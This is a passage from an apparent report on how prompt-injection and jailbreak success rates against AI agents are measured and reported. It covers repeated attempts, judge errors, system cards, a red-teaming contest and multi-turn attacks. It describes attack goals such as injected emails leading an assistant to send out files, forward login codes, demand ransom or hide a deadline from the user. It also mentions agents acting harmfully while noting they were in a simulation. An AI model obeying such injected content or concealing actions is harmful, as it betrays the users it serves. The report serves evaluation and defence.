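This version of Sonnet resisted known attacks much better than the one before it, and the strongest of those attacks succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute then developed attacks for this model using a random subset of the workspace tasks, and tested them on tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so a real attacker may not need to know much about the product.

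AgentDojo gives each attack a single attempt, but the red-teamers must have tried many things on the model before they had an attack worth testing. CAISI does not say how many. An outsider could likewise practise on their own copy of the email assistant and then send the company one polished message, so the company would see only one attempt. A report that gives a single-attempt rate therefore leaves out important information unless it also describes how much trial and error went into the attack.

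For the repeated test, CAISI chose five attacker tasks:

- sending a harmless email to a stranger;
- downloading and running a malicious script;
- forwarding a login code;
- sending personalised phishing emails to everyone the user was meeting that day;
- emailing out the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom.

The malicious script had a high success rate and the theft of files had a low one, so the 57% average for single attempts would be of little use to a company worried mainly about ransom.

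After 25 attempts the average success rate was 80%, so the attack had failed every time in about a fifth of the cases. Both averages would fit an attack that works 71% of the time in four-fifths of cases and never in the rest, and further attempts would then achieve nothing. But they would also fit if the attack works 1% of the time in some of the remaining cases, because 25 attempts would usually miss a success rate that low.

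### A comparison of 392 chances with one

Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison in which the number of attempts may have determined which jailbreak method did better. The researchers who ran it tested their own method and an established one on a version of Llama 2, a now very old open model. They reported success rates of 89% for their method and 31% for the established one, and concluded that theirs was more effective.

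For their own method, the researchers collected 392 responses to each harmful request. A scoring model selected the most promising response, and the judge evaluated only that one. For the rival method, they collected one response per request. The 89% is therefore close to an at-least-once rate over 392 attempts, while the 31% is a single-attempt rate. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the rate with the scoring step was only modestly lower than when the judge could choose from all 392 responses.

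Even an attack that works 1% of the time will almost always succeed at least once in 392 attempts, so the number of attempts could explain the whole gap. The rival method had generated 500 versions of each attack, and the researchers tested only the last. They could easily have made the comparison fairer by giving it 392 attempts too. The new method might still have won, but we can't tell from the published figures.

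Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated part of the experiment on two Llama 2 models, making 49 attempts at each of 100 harmful requests under each of 49 settings. The single-attempt rate stayed at around 20% under almost all the settings, but the at-least-once rate rose as the settings made the model's output more random. Greater randomness lowered the chance of success on many requests but raised it on others from practically zero to a small positive chance. These changes roughly cancelled out in the single-attempt rate but not in the at-least-once rate, because a request with a 2% chance of success per attempt will succeed at least once in 49 attempts about 63% of the time.

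They also tested an attacker who uses no jailbreak method. Sending each of 160 requests 50 times, unchanged, succeeded at least once for 83% of them. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods scored 88% on the same model with about 50 attempts per request, and most of the others scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% may be due to the judging. Both figures are also weak evidence about safety, because Chouldechova and colleagues criticised this set of 160 requests for including harmless questions. But the results do show that a method can look sophisticated when most of its success comes from repetition. Chouldechova and colleagues want anyone who reports an at-least-once rate for a new method to show that it beats simple repetition.

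The label on a success rate often doesn't show how it was calculated. Some researchers use "Top-1" for the share of goals on which at least one version of an attack succeeded, while others use it for the success rate of the single best version across all the goals. Suppose one malicious email always gets the assistant to send contracts but never payroll files, and a second does the reverse. With those two goals, the first definition gives 100% and the second gives 50%. A report therefore has to spell out the calculation.

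### Why one rate cannot be converted into the other

Suppose that testers report a single-attempt rate of 20% for the email assistant, and the company wants to know what an outsider could achieve in ten attempts at each goal. The answer depends on how the successes are spread across the goals. All three assistants in this table have the same average:

| How single attempts succeed | Single-attempt rate | Goals achieved at least once in 10 attempts | Goals achieved on all 10 attempts |
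|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the time on every goal | 20% | 89% | Almost none |
| Half the time on two-fifths of goals, never on the rest | 20% | 40% | 0.04% |
| Always on a fifth of goals, never on the rest | 20% | 20% | 20% |

In general, if p is the chance of success on a particular goal, the single-attempt rate is the average of p over all the goals. The at-least-once rate is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^K. This expression rises steeply when p is small and flattens out as p grows, so for a given average, uneven goals always produce a lower at-least-once rate than even ones. If the single-attempt rate is a, the at-least-once rate must lie between

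a and 1 − (1 − a)^K.

With a single-attempt rate of a = 20% and K = 25 attempts, the at-least-once rate could be anywhere from 20% to 99.6%. The reverse calculation is almost as uninformative, since an at-least-once rate of 80% over 25 attempts is consistent with any single-attempt rate from about 6% to 80%. Both ranges assume that attempts at each goal are independent.

Results for real models fall well inside these limits. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong prompt injections succeeded against that older model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every goal had been equally hard, the last two figures would have been about 38% and 99%. The formula is fairly close at ten attempts but badly wrong at 100, because by then attacks have mostly succeeded on the easier goals and the hard ones remain. For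 Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen, VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, when the formula would have predicted success on practically every goal.

Sometimes one scenario accounts for nearly all the risk. In July 2026, Anthropic reported a test of Claude Opus 5 on 14 screen-based scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Attacks succeeded in 0.54% of the 2,800 attempts, or about 15 times. All of the successes came from one scenario, where about 7.5% of attempts succeeded. If all 14 scenarios had been equally vulnerable, about nine would have failed at least once.

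Multiplying the single-attempt rate by the number of attempts still gives the expected number of successes, however unevenly they are spread. This assumes that attackers choose goals in the same proportions as the testers did. At 20%, a thousand attempts should produce about 200 successes on any of the three assistants in the table. A provider estimating incidents across all its customers therefore needs the single-attempt rate, but a company that wants to know which of its files a persistent outsider would eventually get needs the at-least-once rate.

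The choice also affects how testers should spend their time. With 1,000 runs, they could try 1,000 goals once each or 40 goals 25 times each. Trying more goals gives a better estimate of the single-attempt rate. In the extreme case, where each goal either always succeeds or never does, the 24 extra attempts add no information. The 95% margin of error could then be about 15 percentage points with 40 goals, compared with 3 points with 1,000. But testers who try each goal once can't learn how repeated attempts would change the results, and they are unlikely to think of 1,000 meaningfully different ways for an email assistant to do harm.

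Testers can avoid committing to one number of attempts by publishing the number of successes on each goal. If c out of n attempts at a goal succeeded, the chance that K attempts picked at random from those n include at least one success is

1 − C(n − c, K) / C(n, K),

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K things from n. For the scenario that Opus 5 failed 15 times in 200, ten attempts would have succeeded at least once about 55% of the time. A reader could do the same for each goal and average the results. The calculation only works for numbers of attempts up to n, so 25 attempts per goal can't show what would happen after 200.

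### Requiring an attack to succeed every time

Some researchers think a single success counts for too much. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), who work at the chip company Qualcomm, describe a jailbreak prompt that worked in only five of ten attempts on the model it was made for, although the method behind it had a published success rate of 80% on a newer commercial model. They argue that published rates are inflated by lucky successes, and propose a measure called Consistency for Attack Success. It counts a prompt as successful only if all k evaluations return a verdict of "harmful". If each verdict r is 1 for harmful and 0 for safe, then

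CAS = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₖ.

Monteuuis and colleagues report that requiring more than one success lowers attack success rates by up to 30 percentage points. Going from one evaluation to ten lowered the rates by 12 to 24 points across 11 combinations of attack, model and judge. For one attack, the rate fell from 96% to 80%. When the researchers set the judge's temperature to zero, the rates did not fall at all, so they conclude that the judge's randomness caused the entire decline. The decline therefore reflects how often a judge changed its verdict and is not evidence that jailbreaks fail when someone tries them again.

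The experiment has other limits. The researchers tested open models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, and say it is an open question whether commercial models behave the same way. The size of the test set is also unclear. The paper gives it as ten prompts when explaining why results varied so much between runs, and as 1,000 when calculating confidence intervals. With ten prompts, one changed verdict moves the rate by 10 percentage points.

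A second part of the study comes closer to testing whether attacks are repeatable. While searching for jailbreaks, the researchers submitted each prompt to the model several times and kept it only if every response was judged harmful. Prompts that had passed ten such trials later scored 12 to 30 points higher on the ten-evaluation test than prompts that had passed one. Selecting for consistency therefore produces more dependable attacks, which make it easier for an engineer to confirm a repair.

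The requirement is too strict a measure of risk for most security purposes, though. An attack that works half the time, which would satisfy OpenAI's 50% rule, has about one chance in a thousand of succeeding ten times in a row. Even an attack that works 90% of the time would fail this test about two times out of three. The outsider who wants a contract from the email assistant needs the attack to work only once. Consistency matters more when causing the harm takes many successes, as with an automated scam that collapses if the model refuses to write even one of its next 20 replies.

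### What system cards report

Customers rarely run hundreds of attempts themselves, so they depend on *system cards*, the documents in which developers describe their tests of a new model. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, gives results for different numbers of attempts. These are the figures without the company's additional defences against prompt injection:

| Test | Scenarios | Attempts per scenario | Result for Fable 5.1 |
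|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark of attacks from public contests | 37 | 1, 10 and 15 | 0.1%, 0.7% and 1.0% chance of at least one success |
| Coding, automated attacker | 40 | 200 | 9.26% of attempts; 31 scenarios at least once |
| Coding, stronger automated attacker | 40 | 200 | 56.87% of attempts; 38 scenarios at least once |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 14 | 200 | 0.07% of attempts; 2 scenarios at least once |
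| Using a web browser | 110 | 10 | 2.64% of attempts; 10 scenarios at least once |

The security company Gray Swan ran the benchmark and built the automated attackers, which it had trained on earlier Claude models using the same scenarios as the final test. This gave them more preparation than CAISI's red-teamers, who tested their attacks on new tasks. The coding results are also harder to interpret because an older model answers in place of Fable 5.1 when a safety filter flags a request. In the first coding test, the older Claude Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests that received a valid response. None of the attacks succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The 9.26% therefore fairly describes the product a customer would use, but is little evidence about the new model.

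Reporting both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success is useful because either figure can mislead on its own. The stronger coding attacker succeeded in 90.93% of its attempts against Opus 5, and in 18.21% after Anthropic switched on its *probes*, which check incoming data for injected instructions. It succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios both with and without the probes, so a reader who saw only the number of scenarios would think the probes did nothing. The share of attempts, reported alone, can hide how many scenarios are vulnerable. VentureBeat reported that an automated attacker succeeded in 7.03% of attempts at coding tasks against Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's July card shows that these successes reached 23 of the 40 scenarios.

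The browser and coding results need more care to compare, because the browser test allowed ten attempts per scenario and the coding test allowed 200. Attacks succeeded in 10 of 110 browser scenarios and 31 of 40 coding scenarios, but nobody knows how many more browser scenarios would have failed with another 190 attempts. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, no browser attack succeeded in 1,100 attempts. Repeating attempts at one scenario reveals little about others, so it is safer to count this as zero failures in 110 scenarios. Up to 2.7% of similar scenarios could then still fail within ten attempts, at 95% confidence.

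Clearly stating the number of attempts isn't enough to make two cards comparable. The July card reported a 2.0% chance of Opus 5 failing within 15 attempts on the contest benchmark, and the September card reported 4.8%. Between the two cards, Gray Swan changed the set of scenarios and attacks, and the testing conditions also changed.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's card separates attacks typed directly into a chat, which had a low success rate, from attacks that arrive through tools and outside content, which succeeded more often. Anthropic's cards give failure rates for competing models along with the number of attempts. In the July card, GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6, failed 3.1% of the time with one attempt and 20.0% of the time within 15. In the September card, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash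 failed 9.2% of the time within 15 attempts, the best result for any model not made by Anthropic. Most of the others failed between 24% and 53% of the time.

These comparisons come from a competitor, and the test conditions differed. Anthropic's models ran without their specific defences against prompt injection, while the other companies' models ran through their public services, which may have had such defences. Still, the results for Sol show why a report has to give the number of attempts beside each rate. "About 3%" and "20%" both accurately describe the same model in the same test, and a customer who compared one company's single-attempt rate with another's 15-attempt rate could easily choose the weaker product.

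Among newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every prompt-injection test, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The card for Fable 5.2 also has a section on prompt injection, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers it in a review of the card.

### How often real attackers can try again

The right number of attempts depends on the attacker. Anthropic calls its automated coding and computer-use tests deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually don't know the details of their target and risk detection each time they try. That reasoning applies to someone who keeps trying to break into one company. Another attacker might try many companies once each and not mind which attempts succeed. Anthropic warns that such an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that summarises it.

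For the persistent attacker, a lot depends on whether anyone notices the failures. Suppose each message has a chance p of success, and each failed message has a chance d of getting the sender blocked. If the outsider continues until one of these happens, the chance of eventual success is

p / (p + d(1 − p)).

With p = 2%, an outsider will eventually succeed if the company never notices the failed attempts. If it notices 1% of them, the outsider's chance of success is still about 67%. That chance drops to 17% if the company notices 10% of failures, and to 4% if it notices half. A single-attempt rate is therefore a reasonable guide to the risk for a company that monitors its assistant closely, but it greatly understates the risk for one that doesn't. The formula also understates the risk, because a blocked outsider can often return with a new email address.

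Anthropic gives no detection figures with its argument. A company could estimate d for its own assistant by sending it test messages that are likely to fail and counting how many its monitoring detects. Logs from live products could show how many times real attackers try before they succeed, give up or get caught, but these logs would be incomplete, and the attacks most likely to be missing are those that worked without anyone noticing.

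Evidence about how much effort and money attacks take would help too. Sending another email takes almost none of either, but developing a good attack may take days of work and a paid account that the provider can suspend. CAISI's argument for repeated testing applies when attackers can try many times "without incurring significant costs". If most of the effort and money goes into preparation, attackers may make only a few visible attempts, but good ones. Testers would learn more about such attackers by spending longer on each attack than by repeating a poor one 200 times.

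For the attacker targeting a thousand inboxes, a single-attempt success rate doesn't show whether the same message works on everyone. A rate of 0.1% could mean that any message has a one-in-a-thousand chance in each inbox, so the attacker should expect about one victim per mailing. It could also mean that one message in a thousand works in every inbox and the rest never work, so most mailings would achieve nothing and a rare one would compromise every inbox. The average number of victims is the same in both cases, but a provider would have to prepare for very different incidents. Testers could distinguish them by running the same messages against many mailboxes with different contents and reporting the results for each message.

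Without this evidence, the 25 attempts in the email assistant's scope are a guess about how persistent an outsider would be and how soon the company would notice. If the testers publish the number of successes and attempts for each goal, a reader who expects a less persistent outsider can recalculate the rate for, say, five attempts, but one who expects a more persistent outsider will have to ask for more testing.

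## How success is judged and when results can be compared

The counts in a report depend on how the testers decided which attempts succeeded. If they run the outsider's attack on the email assistant 500 times, they are unlikely to read all 500 logs. They will usually leave most of the judging to a program that looks for a particular tool call, or to a model with written instructions on what counts as a success. Both make mistakes that change the reported success rate.

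### How a judge's errors change the rate

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the rate that testers should expect to measure when they make one attempt per goal:

expected measured rate = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α).

α is the true attack success probability. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that the judge counts as successes. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that the judge counts as successes. The formula assumes that both rates are the same for every goal.

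In their example, attacks succeed 50% of the time against each of two systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. The testers nevertheless measure 46% for system A and 60% for system B. The error rates in this table follow from those figures:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate (α) | 50% | 50% |
| Real successes counted (TPR) | 76% | 90% |
| Failed attacks counted as successes (FPR) | 16% | 30% |
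| Judge's overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected measured rate | 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 46% | 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 60% |

The judge misses more of the successful attacks on A and wrongly counts more of the failed attacks on B as successes. Readers who knew only that the judge was 80% accurate on both systems would have no reason to suspect this. More attempts would only make the testers more confident in a 14-point difference that doesn't exist.

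False positives distort measured success rates most when real successes are rare. Suppose the attack on the email assistant works 2% of the time, and the judge catches 90% of real successes but also flags 5% of failures. The testers will measure a success rate of about 6.7%, and nearly three-quarters of the reported successes will be false. If a patch then cuts the true rate to 0.2%, the measured rate will fall only to about 5.2%, so a tenfold improvement will look like a minor one. Repeated attempts increase the chance of a false positive. With 25 attempts at a goal that the attack can never achieve, this judge would record at least one success about 72% of the time, if its mistakes were independent.

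Judges make different mistakes on different systems. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1, an old model, for a harmful one, but rarely did so with other models. They also cite evidence that models used as judges favour their own output. The attack method can also affect how often judges make mistakes. Some jailbreaks add strings of nonsense characters to a request, and these may produce more of the confused responses that judges tend to flag as harmful.

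*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four judge models with human labels on 6,642 responses, which came from four open models under five kinds of attack. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges did only slightly better than chance on average. For harmful requests sent without a jailbreak, one judge correctly labelled 45% of the responses from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model.

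These figures cover only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful, because the researchers wanted to save labelling. This left out most of the plain refusals, which are easy to judge, so the figures don't mean that judges get half of all attempts wrong. People rated 5,205 of the 6,642 flagged responses, or 78%, as harmless. A judge would be much more accurate over a whole engagement, but the successes in a report come from the responses a judge has flagged, so errors there matter most.

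Attacks that make many attempts benefit most when a judge wrongly flags harmless responses as harmful. One method in the study, Best-of-N, slightly alters a request up to 10,000 times and keeps the response a judge rates most likely to be harmful. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for wrongly flagged responses. They did this by multiplying each attack's rate by the share of its flagged responses that people had confirmed as harmful. The corrected rates may be too low because they leave out harmful responses that the judge missed. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged responses for each goal instead of stopping at the first.

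A panel of judges is a weaker safeguard than it seems. In the same study, the judges agreed almost unanimously on some kinds of request and were still wrong. *AdversaBench* (2026) warns that judges can also appear to agree only because nearly every verdict is the same. If two judges each flag 95% of responses at random, they will agree about 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance, and would be close to zero here.

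For the email assistant, testers can avoid many of these problems by choosing goals that a program can check. For example, a program can search the mail log for contracts sent outside the company. But if it checks only attachments, it will miss a contract that the assistant pasted into the body of a message. It also can't determine whether a summary is false.

### Correcting the rate

Testers who know a judge's error rates can solve the formula for the true rate. If m is the measured rate, then

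α = (m − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For system B this gives (60 − 30) / (90 − 30), or 50%, which is correct. Epidemiologists have long used this calculation to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to model judges. People label a sample of responses that the judge has also labelled, and the testers use this *calibration set* to estimate the two error rates. The confidence interval has to reflect uncertainty from both the calibration set and the test.

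Estimating a judge's true positive rate (TPR) takes a lot of labelling when successes are rare. If 2% of attacks succeed, 1,000 randomly chosen responses will contain about 20 real successes. A judge that catches 18 of them has an estimated TPR of 90%, but the 95% interval runs from about 68% to 99%.

Labelling responses from only one system and reusing the judge's error rates for all the others makes comparisons risky, as Fiedler (2026) explains in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. If testers corrected system A's rate using the error rates from system B, they would get (46 − 30) / (90 − 30), or about 27%. This would widen the false gap between the two equally secure systems from 14 points to 23.

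Fiedler found a similar failure in real data from a test of biology questions rather than attacks. Gemma 3 answered 4.8 percentage points more of the questions correctly than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded the true difference. A different method that used labels from each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at about 15 points.

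Fiedler recommends reporting J, the judge's true positive rate minus its false positive rate, for each system, and the difference in J between them. A low J means the judge can barely distinguish success from failure, and a large difference means testers shouldn't use the same error rates for both systems. Using the same rates can still give a badly wrong answer when the difference is zero, as in Chouldechova and colleagues' example, where J is 0.6 for both systems. Fiedler describes these checks as warning signals and also asks for the underlying error rates, which would reveal the problem in this example.

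### Model judges and people in nine languages

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on a test of AI agents by government institutes from eight countries and the European Commission. One part covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two agents each attempted the same 156 tasks in English and eight other languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, some contained a prompt injection, and others were innocent requests that the agent could handle unsafely. Two other models and people fluent in the language judged each run as a pass or a fail.

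Depending on the language, the larger judge disagreed with the human annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks, and the smaller judge on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The smaller judge's developer claims support only for English, so some of its difficulty with other languages is unsurprising.

People and judges disagreed for several reasons. In one task, the judges classified a request to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one as harmless. Sometimes an agent began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question. People called this a failure because the agent had partly complied, while some judges passed it because the agent hadn't finished. In another case, a judge wrote that the agent had started the task but still gave the verdict "outright refusal".

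The direction of a judge's disagreements with people matters as much as their number. Suppose people mark 60 of 100 runs as failures and a judge disagrees on 25. If the judge is more lenient on all 25, it reports 35 failures, but if the disagreements split evenly between lenient and strict, it still reports about 60. The judges in this exercise were usually more lenient than people, so a company that relied on them would tend to underestimate its failure rate. In Mandarin Chinese, however, both judges were stricter than people, so a company that used one of them to compare the Mandarin and English versions of its email assistant could see a difference that came entirely from the judge.

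Some of the disagreement may come from the annotators, who sometimes reached different verdicts on the same run. Some were also more willing than others to mark a case as impossible to assess. The institutes ran each combination of agent and language only once, and Seah and colleagues advise against reading much into small differences.

In *SIRAJ* (2025), a model judge agreed with human labels on 94 of 100 test cases involving agents built on GPT-5-mini. With a sample of that size, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 87% to 98%, which is still well above the rates in the joint exercise. The two studies used different tasks, agents and instructions for the judge, so it isn't clear which difference explains the gap. A company therefore can't rely on a published accuracy figure and has to check a judge on its own product.

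### Tasks that don't measure the intended harm

Even with a perfect judge, a test can't measure a harm that its tasks don't represent. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that testers could define failure as any response containing the word "hibiscus". Every judge would apply this rule correctly, but the results would be irrelevant to safety.

A real example is the study that used the 160 supposedly harmful requests. It reported that jailbreaks on political topics succeeded more than 80% of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Only one of the ten political requests clearly broke OpenAI's policy, so most of those successes may not have been violations.

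Agent tasks can be ambiguous in the same way. In the joint exercise, annotators had to decide whether an agent could properly send a doctor someone's personal data with the name included, and whether unblocking a website was always unsafe. Seah and colleagues recommend settling such cases for each task before judging begins.

Artificial test environments caused other problems. Some agents treated an injected instruction in a web page as ordinary text to copy. This counted as a pass, but it may have happened because the injection was unrealistic. Other agents carried out a harmful task while noting that they were in a simulation. In English, about 30% of the innocent tasks failed because the agent couldn't complete them, so it's unknown whether a more capable agent would have acted safely.

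The definition of a pass also limits what the results can be compared with. On the tasks that contained an injection, an agent failed if it either obeyed the attacker or refused the user's harmless request. This makes sense for a company that wants a safe and useful assistant. But subtracting the larger agent's pass rates of about 33% to 57% from 100% doesn't give an attack success rate, because some of the failures didn't involve a successful attack.

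### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the contest that CAISI summarised. Gray Swan hosted the contest, with $40,000 in prizes, and 464 people took part over three weeks. The organisers designed 41 scenarios for agents that used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. They left four trial scenarios out of the final results for each model.

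To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and usually also not mention it in its final reply. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email. A malicious message makes the assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user never learns of the deadline.

The contest had two kinds of judge. A program, the *tool judge*, checked whether the agent had taken the specified action. A model, the *prompt judge*, scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on criteria such as concealment, and each score had to exceed 7. Of the 41 scenarios, 32 used both judges, seven used only the tool judge and two used only the prompt judge. The organisers based the threshold of 7 on earlier contests and did not tune it on the new data.

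The concealment requirement lowers attack success rates more for some models than for others. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those cases also satisfied the prompt judge. For Claude Opus 4.5, about 24% of the cases with a harmful action also satisfied the prompt judge. A company that objects to any stolen contract, whether or not the employee notices, would want to count every harmful action, which would make the rate nearly twice as high for Gemini and about four times as high for Opus. Gemini's rate was 17 times that of Opus under the contest's rule, but would be about eight times as high under this one.

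The choice of denominator makes just as much difference. Participants could try an attack and see the agent's response without asking for a verdict, which Dziemian and colleagues call a chat. If the response looked promising, they could submit the attack for judging. After removing duplicates, the organisers counted 271,588 chats, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes:

- 8,648 / 271,588 = 3.2% of chats;
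- 8,648 / 67,634 = 12.8% of submissions.

Both figures are correct. The published rates for individual models are calculated per chat, which is better for estimating how often an attempt works. The chat rate counts every unsubmitted attack as a failure, so it misses successes that participants didn't notice or didn't bother to submit. The submission rate leaves out most of the obvious failures and mainly reflects how well participants could recognise a success. Comparing one contest's chat rate with another's submission rate could show a fourfold difference between identical models.

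Measured by chats, attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced both. CAISI, which contributed to the analysis, says such comparisons can help users understand the risks of different models.

### How far to trust the Arena's ranking

Participants chose which models and scenarios to attack, so the models did not face equal tests. Gemini received about 19,600 attempts and Opus about 12,000. A few skilled people also had a large influence on the results. Dziemian and colleagues found five families of attacks that worked across several scenarios and models with only small changes, and four of the five each came from a single person. If one of these people had spent the contest on a different model, that model's attack success rate might have been higher.

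The models also ran under different conditions. Most had step-by-step reasoning turned off, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and two others had it on. Three models couldn't process images, so they skipped the scenarios that used a screen. Attacks on Gemini succeeded most often in these scenarios, at a rate of 16.2%, compared with 8.9% in scenarios that used text-based tools. A model's overall rate therefore depends partly on which scenarios it faced and how many attempts each one received.

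Dziemian and colleagues have good reasons to think that much of the ranking is still real. The contest hid the models' names, and most models drew between 130 and 160 attackers. The number of attackers had no clear relationship to the success rate. Successes also accumulated at a fairly steady pace for each model, and the ranking stayed much the same throughout.

After the contest, they also reran 2,679 successful attacks against every model, which removed the differences in effort. Opus was again the most resistant, with 2.5% of attacks succeeding. Gemini, at 45%, was no longer the weakest, since attacks succeeded 51% of the time against Amazon's Nova 1 Premier and 53% against Qwen3 VL. Opus's first place therefore seems reliable, but the order of the weakest models depends on which attacks the testers use.

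The rerun also has a weakness, because most of its attacks came from less resistant models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL worked on Opus, while the 44 that had worked on Opus succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. A fixed set of attacks found on weak models will therefore make a strong model look safer than it would if people were trying to break it. Attacks also didn't always work again on the model where they had first succeeded, and the contest had tested each attack only once per model.

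The attackers also knew more than an outsider normally would. They saw the conversation before the injection, knew exactly which tool call they had to trigger, and could see which tools the agent had used. The organisers asked companies to turn off filters and other safeguards outside the model. An outsider attacking the email assistant would have to guess most of what these attackers knew, and might also face a filter.

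Dziemian and colleagues go too far when they conclude that their rates are an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single message. The rates average over many clumsy experiments by people who were learning as they went, and an expert with a polished attack can do much better than the average. Giving attackers generous knowledge raises the measured rate and unskilled attempts lower it, so it isn't clear whether the rate is too high or too low for any particular product.

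Anthropic proposed the contest and commented on its design and on the paper, and its models did best. Participants couldn't see the models' names, so favouritism during the attacks is unlikely, but the choice of scenarios and success criteria can still affect a ranking.

### One message or a whole conversation

Each Arena attack had a single chance to influence the agent. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) compares single-turn tests, in which an attacker sends one message, with multi-turn tests, in which the attacker can reply and adapt. Conley and Chang work for Cisco, which sells AI security products and so benefits if customers doubt developers' published safety scores. Their data cover 15 commercial models, with 2,006 single prompts per model and 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total.

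The two tests ranked the models differently. These are some of the results:

| Model | Single-turn success rate | Multi-turn success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

GPT-5.4 appeared far safer than Nova 2 Lite in the single-turn results, but less safe in the multi-turn results. For eight of the 15 models, the single-turn and multi-turn rates differed by more than 15 percentage points.

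The Nova result also suggests that the tests differed in more than the number of messages. An attacker who can continue a conversation can also stop after the first message. If both tests had used the same goals and opening messages, and counted a conversation as a success once any message worked, the extra turns could not have lowered the overall success rate. The different rankings are therefore good evidence that a single-turn score can't replace a multi-turn one, but they don't isolate the effect of conversation.

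The comparison between the two Grok settings is cleaner because the model and the test stayed the same. Turning reasoning on roughly halved the multi-turn rate. A customer might never learn which setting a product uses, so Conley and Chang want providers to document how such settings affect safety.

Cisco's multi-turn attacks came from 1,456 conversations, with nearly five attacks in each. The published margins of error treat every attack as independent, so they are probably too narrow. Conley and Chang also relied on Cisco's existing verdicts about which attacks succeeded, and did not set out to check how reliable those verdicts were. If Cisco's judge made more mistakes on long conversations than on single replies, those mistakes could account for some of the change in ranking.

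### What a report has to state

Official guidance on reporting mostly covers simpler tests. When NIST introduced its draft on automated benchmarks, it said that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluation were only starting to emerge. NAAIMES excludes red teaming. It also excludes tests of agents, because they raise further questions about reliability and about the software and test environment around the model. Princeton University researchers offered NIST their own findings on the reliability of agents in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry department, ISED, sets out disclosure principles for developers, government agencies and independent researchers.

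The more specific requests come mainly from researchers:

| What to state | Who asks for it |
|---|---|
| What counts as success on each task, including partial compliance | Chouldechova and colleagues; Seah and colleagues |
| What the attacker knew and could do | Chouldechova and colleagues |
| Safety-relevant settings, such as reasoning mode and safeguards | Conley and Chang |
| How the testers combined attempts into a rate | Chouldechova and colleagues |
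| Single-turn and multi-turn rates, side by side | Conley and Chang |
| How much searching it took to find the failures | *AdversaBench* |
| The judge's error rates, separately for each system | Chouldechova and colleagues; Fiedler |
| Whether the rates are raw or corrected, and how many human labels the correction used | Fiedler |
| Confidence intervals, and which sources of uncertainty they include | Fiedler; *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* |
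| Results for each type of scenario or attack strategy | Seah and colleagues; Conley and Chang |
| Which of those results rest on few attempts | Conley and Chang |

When reports state all this, readers can use the conditions of conceptual coherence and measurement validity to check whether two rates are comparable, though the rates may still fail those conditions.

The number of attempts in each category is easy to overlook and can change how a reader interprets a result. In Cisco's multi-turn data, most combinations of model and harm category contain only five attacks, so one extra success in any of these raises the success rate by 20 percentage points. Conley and Chang rightly label these results as leads for further testing.

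For a small company, measuring the judge's error rates will cost the most, because people have to label responses from every system being compared. The success criteria, settings and raw counts will cost the least, because the testers should already have them. A company that can't afford the labelling could still publish a sample of flagged and unflagged responses, with sensitive content removed, so that readers can see what the judge was counting.

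### Whether rankings carry over to real products

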